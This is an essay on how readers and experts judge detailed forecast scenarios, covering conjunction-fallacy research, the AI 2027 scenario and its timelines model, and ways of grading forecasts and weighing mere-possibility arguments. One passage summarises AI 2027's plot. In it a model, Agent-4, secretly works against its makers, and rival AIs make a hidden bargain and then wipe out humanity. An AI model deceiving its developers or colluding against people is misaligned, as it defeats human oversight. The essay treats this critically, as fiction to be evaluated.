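*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that most of these people are giving a sensible answer to a different question. The researchers gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual choice. They then asked the students to explain the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases of the word had a mathematical meaning. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and "conceivability" also came up several times.

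Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain this by the ordinary rules of conversation. People assume that what they are told is relevant, but Linda's student politics would be irrelevant if the task were only to notice that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. If "probable" means something closer to "plausible", the feminist bank teller is the better answer. This fits Derbyshire's later finding that people take the two words to mean much the same.

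They then described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. In one study none of the 20 participants broke the rule, and in another only 3 of 23 did. When they instead asked for the probability that one of the 200 women, picked at random, fitted each description, 16 of 24 participants broke it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Linda proves that people can't reason about chance. It helps less with scenarios, because a reader normally sees one story without the bare outcome to compare it with. In one of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own studies, people estimated how many words in a 2,000-word passage had seven letters and ended in "ing", and how many had seven letters with "n" in the sixth position. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Among people who estimated both numbers, only 26% got the order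 wrong. But when separate groups each estimated one number, the averages were 425 for the "ing" words and 212 for the larger class, even though the question never mentioned probability.

Kahneman and Hertwig later designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. He proposed wording with "and are", which he thought could only mean both. Kahneman expected the effect to survive. Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman had predicted the result, which they described with Mellers in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001).

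Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. When the questionnaire also asked how many were high school teachers, the average estimate was 40 for the combined description in Hertwig's wording and 25 for bank tellers alone. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the extra question, with averages of 22 and 21, but returned when they included five extra questions, with averages of 23 and 14. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome it under some conditions.

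Two decades later, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test without extra questions on 1,032 people. This time participants judged that about 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and about 19 or 20 were feminist bank tellers, whichever wording they saw. The ambiguity of "and" therefore doesn't explain the result. But the effect disappeared for a second character, James, a rebellious child of artists, whose details if anything made participants' estimates slightly lower. So we can't use Linda's figures to estimate how much Marta's harbour lights add to anyone's fear of a blackout.

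Hertwig also distrusts comparisons between separate groups of people, and he has a point. He cites Michael Birnbaum, who used such a comparison to show that people rate 9 as a larger number than 221, presumably because 9 makes them think of small numbers and 221 of much larger ones. The result doesn't mean that people can't count, but it does show that how large a number seems depends on what else comes to mind. The same is true of how probable a scenario seems to somebody who has just read it. Tversky and Kahneman found that even people with advanced training in statistics did about as badly as everyone else on the Linda problem when they saw only one of the two statements, though they did better when the experimenters made the relation between the statements obvious.

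Researchers can also avoid the word "probable" by asking people to bet. Nobody should pay more for a bet on two events both happening than for a bet on one of them at the same stakes. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues used clearly worded statements and found the error as often with bets as with questions about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also discouraged people from reading "a bank teller" as "a bank teller who isn't a feminist", and still found frequent errors. Misreadings therefore explain part of the Linda result, perhaps a large part, but people still make the error when researchers try hard to prevent misreadings.

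### Imagining is enough

A story can make an event seem more likely even when people aren't comparing a short version with a long one. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll describes asking some people, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, people tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely, although they had learned nothing about either candidate.

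Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that when people imagine or explain an event, they temporarily assume it is true, interpret the evidence in that light, and look for more that fits. He also argued that they don't fully return to their earlier view when they stop. Somebody who has explained how the agent blacked out the region may therefore find the green lines in a real control room ominous.

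People who write a scenario have usually imagined and explained it far more thoroughly than any participant in these experiments. If Koehler is right, this makes the writers poor judges of how likely it is, however honest they are. This is a good reason to have other people estimate the probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues propose to do with insurance underwriters.

Detail can mislead experts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, including whether Quebec would secede. When they divided the broad possibilities into more specific ones and thought about how each could happen, their probabilities rose until they added up to more than one. The total should not have exceeded one, because no two of these futures could both happen. Remembering a neglected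 danger can justify a higher estimate for it, but then the estimate for something else has to fall.

Tetlock found that scenarios most harmed the forecasts of flexible thinkers, who drew on many ideas and otherwise tended to forecast better. These people could see how almost anything might happen, and gave too much probability to too many futures. He had expected scenarios to help the more dogmatic experts by opening their minds.

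Montgomery and Nelson apply this research to military scenarios about AI. They expect more detailed and vivid scenarios to seem more likely, and they warn that such scenarios can "prime" the imagination so that other outcomes seem less likely. They may well be right, but they infer this from the general psychology of judgment and report no experiment with AI scenarios. The effect was clear for Linda and absent for James, so it is unclear how much, if at all, it would influence readers of a scenario such as AI 2027. A simple direct test would have one group read the full scenario and another read a one-sentence statement of its outcome, then ask both groups to estimate the outcome's probability as a percentage.

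### Making people count

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the combination the higher figure. That share fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the questions were about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

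We can do the same with the power cut by imagining 1,000 utilities exactly like this one. In 500 of them, the agent gets control of switching. In 100 of those, it gives a wrong command at peak load. The operators miss the command in 30 of those 100, and the failure spreads across the region in 3 of those 30. After counting down from 1,000 to 3, a reader is unlikely to think that the version with the harbour lights happens more often than the version without them. The counts are no more accurate than the invented probabilities behind them, but they make it obvious that each new condition leaves fewer cases.

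Consulting other people can also reduce the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, offering small payments for the right answer, and found significantly fewer errors than in the original. Errors fell dramatically when participants could consult one another, especially when the groups grew from two people to three. Charness and colleagues doubt that the mistake matters much in real economic decisions. The group result is encouraging for company boards, where somebody is likely to object, but less so for a person reading a scenario alone. The payment result fits poorly with the betting experiments, in which a stake did little to help.

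A remedy aimed more directly at stories is to explain how things could end differently. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, had people explain how one outcome could happen and then how another could, which reduced the influence of the first explanation. Any plausible alternative would do, even if it wasn't the exact opposite, because explaining it seemed to start people thinking about further possibilities. Far-fetched alternatives had little effect.

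So a utility that gives its staff Marta's story could also ask them to write a version of the evening in which a colleague notices the open breaker and closes it in time. They would have to invent details for that version too, including what made him look up.

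## Forecasts written as stories, and how accurate they have been

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is probably the best-known scenario forecast about advanced technology. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In their announcement, Kokotajlo and Lifland stressed that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare.

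The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each AI model to speed up the research behind the next one. During 2027 it goes from automating its programmers' work to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Then it comes out that Agent-4, OpenBrain's most advanced model, has been working against the company, and the reader chooses between two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain is only months ahead of China, so it makes superficial repairs and carries on. The American and Chinese AIs strike a secret bargain, oversee a huge economic boom and then kill humanity with a plague. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up some of its lead to build models that people can understand better, which it then develops into a superintelligence that does what its makers want.

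### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote it in chronological order, starting with the end of 2024, and paused at the stranger events of 2027 for the war games that produced the lie-detector idea. They drew on these games but decided not to simply write one up. In late December 2024 they sent out a draft, and more than 100 people commented on it, including think-tank staff and congressional aides. Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess.

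Some of those guesses had much more evidence behind them than others. The team had trend data on computing power, but nobody they asked knew who would win the 2028 presidential election, so they picked J. D. Vance. In an earlier draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. When that didn't happen, they switched to a future with no meaningful regulation. The guesses all appear in the same confident present tense, so a reader can't tell from the prose which ones rest on data.

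The dates need similar care. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late. Lifland's own median for AI that could take over the coding in AI research was 2030, about three years later than in the story.

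Writing a story forwards also tends to make it move too fast. Suppose the utility in the power-cut example has to get through four stages before its agent controls switching. Each stage takes one year with probability 0.5, two years with probability 0.3 and four years with probability 0.2. One year is the most likely time for each stage, so a writer who always asks what will probably happen next will have the agent in control after four years. But if the delays are independent, the chance of getting through all four stages that quickly is 0.5^4, or about 6%, and the most likely total is eight years. A writer can guard against this by fixing the overall pace in advance, as the team seems to have done, but must then justify that pace.

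### What the writers get out of it

Kokotajlo doesn't expect the exact sequence to happen, but he says that writing year by year made him think about things he would otherwise have missed. While writing an earlier scenario in 2021, for example, he had to ask what chatbots would say when millions of people asked about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that users would then demand more personality. While writing another scenario at OpenAI, which was never published, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for safety regulation.

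He also wants people to be able to check his forecasts later. He thinks one reason experts rarely write scenarios is that nobody can criticise them for thoughts they never wrote down. If two people each write a scenario with dates, even a page long, they can find where their predictions start to differ. At one of his exercises, participants had three hours to write, then taped their scenarios to a wall from the fastest future to the slowest and discussed the differences.

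One sceptic accepted this kind of challenge in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a rival forecast whose author realised that being right wouldn't count without a public prediction. It predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. AI 2027 predicts the opposite, so at least one of the two forecasts will be wrong.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, but the benefits go mostly to the writers, or to readers who are prepared to wait. Someone who reads AI 2027 on its own gets one future with two endings. Kokotajlo has responded to worries about an illusion of certainty by calling for many more branches, written by many more people. His team held a contest to encourage this and received about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor.

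### The curve behind the date

The team published research supplements with the story, including a computer model that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a system that could do the coding work of AI research about thirty times as fast and as cheaply as people. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed the model's code in 2025 and concluded that the model was badly built.

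The simpler of the model's two methods starts with "time horizons", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that the horizon would first double in 4.5 months. In the version that titotal attacked most, every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings, in months, is then

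4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

Ten doublings take about 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks. Twenty doublings take just under 40 months and bring it to about 130 working years. However many doublings there are, their total time never reaches 45 months, so at 45 months the horizon is infinite. This is true for any starting value, so even an AI whose horizon was a billionth of a second in 2025 would have an infinite horizon before the end of 2029.

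A curve with this property can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the model stopped using it once the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. But the curve makes other disagreements almost irrelevant. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. That disagreement changes the forecast by more than two years if doublings always take 4.5 months, but by only about eight months on the accelerating curve. The forecasters gave this curve a probability of roughly 40%, and they used the same 10% figure in every simulation of it, without allowing for the possibility that it was 5% or 15%.

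titotal found little support for the figure. One argument in the write-up was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this works the other way. If the old models sat unreleased for longer, they reached their abilities earlier than the graph suggests, so growth since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another problem was the way the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research. When titotal ran that equation backwards, it implied that progress had sped up by more than half since 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the benefit from AI tools was between 3% and 30%.

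The team preferred its second method, which began with a curve fitted to scores on a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score, and these differed considerably from the curve's. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables. The method then added several more delays, which the forecasters estimated directly.

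titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the data could not settle which was better.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, promised corrections, and stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also asked what model people should use instead, since decisions have to be based on something. titotal preferred plans that would work under very different timings. Lifland at first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't change the team's median much, then edited the reply to say they might. His revised model allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure and put the arrival of superhuman coders about two years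 later.

### What a model adds to a story

The team no longer relies mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, and people disagree about how far the trend will accelerate, which can change the forecast enormously. Both problems were among titotal's objections.

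Their new favourite measure is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the model needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be about 20 when AI can take over coding completely. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to spring 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a wait of about 13 months, and 1.2 gives about 33.

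Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him about the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement would be a better reason if the inputs were measurements, but he had guessed most of them. In a footnote to the update, the forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers.

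The pace of the story came from Kokotajlo's median, and most of the numbers that mattered in the model came from the forecasters' judgement. Readers who see a story next to charts and code may well think that the model produced the story, or at least confirmed it. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines supplement, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, but the story could use only one date.

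A popular graph made the confusion worse by showing METR's data with a smooth accelerating line that people took to be AI 2027's prediction. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the line didn't come from the timelines model and was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

Even a perfect timelines model would support only part of the story. A utility could improve the first number in the power-cut table by studying when it will hand switching over to its agent, but it would learn nothing about whether the operators will miss a wrong command. Similarly, a growth curve for coding ability is not evidence about whether Agent-4 would deceive its makers. The model therefore made the ending seem somewhat better supported than it was. It also gave critics something definite to attack. titotal could find the 10% and show what followed from it, which nobody can do with a date that a novelist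 chose.

### The forecast from 2021

People paid attention to AI 2027 partly because Kokotajlo had written a forecast as a story before. He started *What 2026 Looks Like* at the AI Impacts workshop and published it in 2021, after what he remembers as about two months of half-time work. It describes, year by year, a world getting used to chatbots.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's forecast, "He got it all right", and then took some of it back. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. Kokotajlo says he got "a bunch of stuff wrong".

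The forecast is still impressive, because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021 and few people outside the field were thinking about how companies would manage a chatbot's personality. But the praise comes from a co-author of his next scenario, who listed hits and misses without giving an overall score. We also know about *What 2026 Looks Like* because it turned out well. If 200 people write forecasts and each has a 1% chance of looking this good by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

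Many confident forecasts about AI fail. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many of them, with one evaluator's verdicts. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the evaluator judged "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did.

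Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written a forecast as accurate as his, but most of them were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If he is right, knowledge shared by many specialists explains his success better than luck does. A second forecast can help check this, and AI 2027 is a fairer test than its predecessor because readers singled it out before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

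### Marking AI 2027

The AI Futures Project marked its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. For each quantity, the team compared the actual speed of progress with the speed in the story, so a value of 1 meant that reality was keeping up and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall figure of about 65%. It also lists these results:

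| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion a year |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's was $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | The gap was two months at most |

A different averaging method would have given a higher overall score. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged within each category first to keep computing power from counting for so much. That choice was sensible, and the fact that it lowered the score is some evidence of good faith.

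Other choices affected the results just as much. By METR's measurements of coding ability, progress ran at 1.04 times the story's pace when the team took that pace from a typical run of its 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times when it used the popular graph, which the team now says contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research progressed at just 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, an author said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

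The team commented on the descriptive passages and found most of them on pace. In the story, AI agents impress in demonstrations and bungle ordinary tasks, yet many companies adopt them, which describes 2025 well. But some passages were already true in April 2025, as the team admits, and others are too vague to grade easily. In the story, for example, companies "frequently" update their models. The team counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent, while one reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave it a B.

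*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), apparently by someone outside the team, was more favorable. It found that essentially everything due by August had happened by the end of September 2025. Events that spanned five months in the story had taken about six, a little over 80% of the predicted pace, although the author notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The team graded its forecasts again in August 2026 and arrived at 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the clearest misses in February. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data. One new miss was the story's prediction that China's government would bring its AI projects together in mid-2026 and give them priority for chips. The team thinks it would have heard if this had happened. Another was that the fictional OpenBrain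 is better protected against criminal hackers than the real companies are.

Public attention to AI scored worst, because the survey the team had chosen showed no growth. One of the authors suggested in the comments that the category perhaps shouldn't have counted, since public awareness doesn't make AI progress any faster. A reader replied that the authors' sense of growing public interest came from the kind of people they meet, and that he trusted the survey more. The author's point about timelines is reasonable, but it is much easier to notice that a measure is unsuitable after it has produced a bad score. All self-grading has this problem, however honest the graders are. An outsider could have settled the list of predictions and the averaging method in April 2025, and then graded every prediction.

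### Novelists and futurists

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research collected several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, mainly from their nonfiction. Of the predictions Arb could mark as clearly right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists seemed fine.

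Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, came to nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. He reviewed well-known futurists and judged that most were right about a tenth of the time or less. He also thought Karnofsky's favourable view depended on generous scoring. The futurists who did better tended to know one field in depth. That fits Kokotajlo, who credits his success in 2021 to following AI closely for years.

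Luu and Arb assessed different people, so both sets of marks could be fair. But the marks also depend heavily on who gives them. "Software will play a growing part in running the grid" can hardly fail, and a lenient marker would score it the same as "in August 2031 the agent opens the wrong breaker". Getting half right would be a poor result for predictions as vague as the first, but a remarkable one for predictions as specific as the second. To interpret a percentage, we would need to know how often an ordinary well-informed person would have been right about the same things.

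Arb counted failed predictions as well as successful ones, so its assessment is much more reliable than the impression of readers who remember Clarke mainly for communications satellites and have forgotten most of what else he predicted. But Arb worked mainly from essays and interviews, where the writers were speaking for themselves, so its results give us little idea of how accurate their novels were.

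### The part that hasn't come due

In its February assessment, the AI Futures Project used its score to adjust the date of the story's ending. The story takes 21 months to get from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, so the events the story sets in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

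This is a reasonable way to adjust a date if the later events are going to happen, but it doesn't show whether they will. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about what those results lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about timelines. Some people expect human-level AI later than others do because they expect slower progress on benchmarks. Others expect the same scores but think benchmarks are a worse guide to real ability, and good scores in 2025 don't settle that disagreement.

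The power-cut story has the same problem. If the utility gives its agent control of switching in June 2029, as in the dated version, the probability of the full story, including the blackout, doubles from 0.003 to 0.006. But the probability of a rival story, in which the agent takes over and goes ten years without giving a wrong command at peak load, also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8. Both forecasters can claim a success, yet the rival story is still 133 times as probable as the blackout story, just as it was before the handover.

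The near-term part of AI 2027 is similar. It predicted better coding agents and fast-growing revenue, but so did many people who think AI will turn out well. Only events that the two sides predicted differently could be much evidence about the ending. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that it grades benchmarks and revenue rigorously but can't do the same for the claims about whether AI systems share their makers' goals, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

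Other forecasts also put their biggest claims last. *Situational Awareness* (2026) scores the dated forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on AI after two years. It grades some of the nearer-term claims but has to leave AI that does the work of a researcher as "open", and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, as "pending".

The forecasts keep moving. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues corrected press reports about their changing views. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* records that they pointed out they had never been confident of 2027. By April, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, saying in its title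 that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He thinks people should prepare for both possibilities, and that it is a bad plan to rely on the crucial events happening in 2027.

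## Whether the mere possibility of a future is a reason to act

Mowshowitz wants people to prepare for an event that he considers slightly less likely than not, and with odds like that his advice is easy to defend. But many people who warn about a future give no odds at all. They admit that their story is only one possible future, and maintain that it still has implications for what we should do now. For the power cut, their argument would go like this:

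1. A utility's switching agent could black out a whole region.
2. Such a blackout would do great harm.
3. The utility can do something now that would make it less likely.
4. Therefore, the utility should do it now.

The three premises can all be true and the conclusion false. For example, the only effective precaution might be to run the grid without any software, which could cost more than the blackout would. The argument moves from "possible" to "worth acting on" between the third line and the fourth, and it needs another premise there:

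3a. The danger is likely enough and bad enough to justify the cost of the precaution, including any harm the precaution might do.

A story can support the first two premises but not this one. How much support this premise needs depends on what the "implications" are. An engineer needs very little reason to spend an afternoon reading the agent's logs, while a government needs strong reasons to ban such agents.

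The reply that this is "only one possible future" doesn't refute the warning either, because the same is true of every future anyone can describe, including a quiet decade in which the agent never makes a mistake. The speaker may mean that this future is very improbable, or that nobody has given a reason to single it out. Those are good objections, but the speaker would have to argue for them.

### The loaded pistol

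Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that draws a practical conclusion from the fact that an action could lead to something. In the negative form, A can lead to B and B would be bad, so nobody should do A. For example, an opponent of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, might argue against it because it could lead to new means of mind control. In the positive form, A can lead to B and B would be good, so somebody should do A. An enthusiast might argue for nanotechnology because it could lead to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Hansson observes that each side readily notices the uncertainty in the other's predictions but plays down the uncertainty in its own.

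Some arguments from mere possibility are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down. He loses nothing by doing so, and pulling the trigger offers no benefit that could outweigh his death. The worry also makes sense because people load guns, whereas it would make no sense for a teacup.

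Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the organ that needs them, because the devices might have severe toxic effects that doctors would discover only after years of use. This argument has the same form as the warning about the pistol, but Hansson finds it much less persuasive. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, and stopping the research would give up that possibility.

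People can sometimes strengthen such an argument by replacing the possibility with a probability. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend replies that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die early because they smoke. Once the friend gives a probability, the smoker's answer no longer works. People often can't strengthen arguments about unbuilt technologies this way, because nobody has the figures.

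The smoker's answer also points to a more general problem, that there is no limit to the number of mere possibility arguments. Almost anything a person does could start a quarrel that grows into a social conflict and finally a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson would leave such possibilities out of most decisions, unless there is some reason to think one option makes them more credible than another.

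He warns in particular that people may consider only the possibilities somebody has already put to them, or may pick the ones that suit what they already believe. A well-told scenario makes the first mistake very easy.

### Two tests

Hansson offers two ways to sort these arguments. One is the test of alternative effects, in which we look for an opposite result that the same action might have. Suppose somebody argues against an action because it could lead to a bad outcome. The argument fails if the action could also lead to a good outcome that is at least as plausible, and at least as important to bring about as the bad one is to prevent. If the two are equally important, this does not create a case for the action.

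Hansson applies this test to brain implants. They might allow one person to control another's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's movement and sense of touch. A harder example is the fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. The same robots could gather intelligence, which could prevent wars if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight. A critic might reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't decide which side is right. He thinks the test is useful because both sides have to state their assumptions, such as whether better weapons make war more likely.

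For the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. Hansson concludes that the "nano divide" some critics fear, between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who don't, probably isn't an argument against nanotechnology in particular. The world already has such divides in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology could add another, including whatever got the money instead of nanotechnology. The test also applies to hopes. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to desalinate seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until somebody can outline how it would be done, this is at most a reason to fund research in general.

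The power-cut story does poorly on both tests if its author wants utilities to reject switching agents altogether. An agent might prevent blackouts by noticing a failing line before any person could, and a tired operator can also open the wrong breaker at peak load. The argument needs a danger specific to agents. For example, twenty utilities might buy the same software, and it would make the same mistake in all of them on the same hot evening, which twenty tired operators are unlikely to do.

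The author could also ask for less, such as only requiring a second person to confirm each command at peak load. The utility could still use the agent, so the hope that agents will prevent blackouts would no longer count against the proposal. The best objection would be that confirmation might delay an urgent command, a narrower question that engineers can study.

One weakness of the tests is that possibilities are unlimited, so a determined person can always think of a good outcome to set against a bad one. The visitor in the arms factory might say that pulling the trigger could frighten him into leading a better life. Hansson's requirement that the rival outcome be no less plausible rules this out, but two people who disagree about a technology will probably also disagree about which outcomes are plausible. Earlier experiments on detail also suggest that whichever outcome has the better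 story will seem more plausible than it should.

### Five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a longer procedure for technologies whose effects nobody can predict. It starts with a search for possibilities that count for and against using the technology. The utility would write down that its agent might cause a blackout, that it might prevent one, and that operators might forget how to run the grid without it.

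Next, scientists try to refute each possibility or make it more specific. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), gives the example of polywater, a supposed form of water that caused alarm in 1969. People feared it would grow by consuming ordinary water until none was left on Earth, killing everything. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist.

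Scientists can't always rule out a possibility so completely. Nobody can prove that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine will never contribute to autism in any child. But researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that if "possible" means only that something can't be ruled out, it is just as possible that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

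The two tests form the third step, and the fourth is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Hansson considers whether the danger is new, whether its effects would be limited in space and time, and whether the technology would disturb a complex system. The switching agent is fairly new and the grid is certainly complex, but a blackout affects one region and ends when the power comes back. An organism that could spread around the world on its own would be much more worrying, even if people knew just as little about its probability.

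Novelty mattered in the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008, people who feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth went to court to stop it. Hansson notes that particles from space hit the planet all the time with energies as high or higher. Physicists could use this to answer the fear without first settling every question about what the collisions might produce.

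Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. We imagine looking back on the decision from several futures and choose a course that we could defend in all of them, given what we knew when we chose. If the utility had refused to pay for a second operator and the region had lost power, its managers would find the refusal hard to defend. If they had paid and nothing had happened, they could easily justify the expense. But managers who had rejected the agent altogether might have to explain a blackout that it would have prevented.

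Genetic engineering shows how a community can take a possibility seriously for a limited time. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments, researchers voluntarily put off some kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the work resumed with safeguards. Hansson thinks later evidence has confirmed this decision. He also complains that activists and some ethicists still write as if the old uncertainties remained.

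Precautions can outlast their reasons. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but as of 2020 many countries still had one, which reduced the number of donors. People who argue that a precaution would do little harm should therefore consider how long it may last.

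The five steps are most useful for removing bad arguments and identifying what kind of evidence would help evaluate the rest. They don't produce a number, and two careful people could follow them all and still disagree.

### When "if" turns into "then"

Hansson's procedure works only while people remember that they are dealing with a possibility. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complains that they tend to forget this halfway through a sentence. A writer starts with an "if" about a technology that may never exist and moves to a "then" about a problem that needs attention today, and people stop asking whether the technology will arrive.

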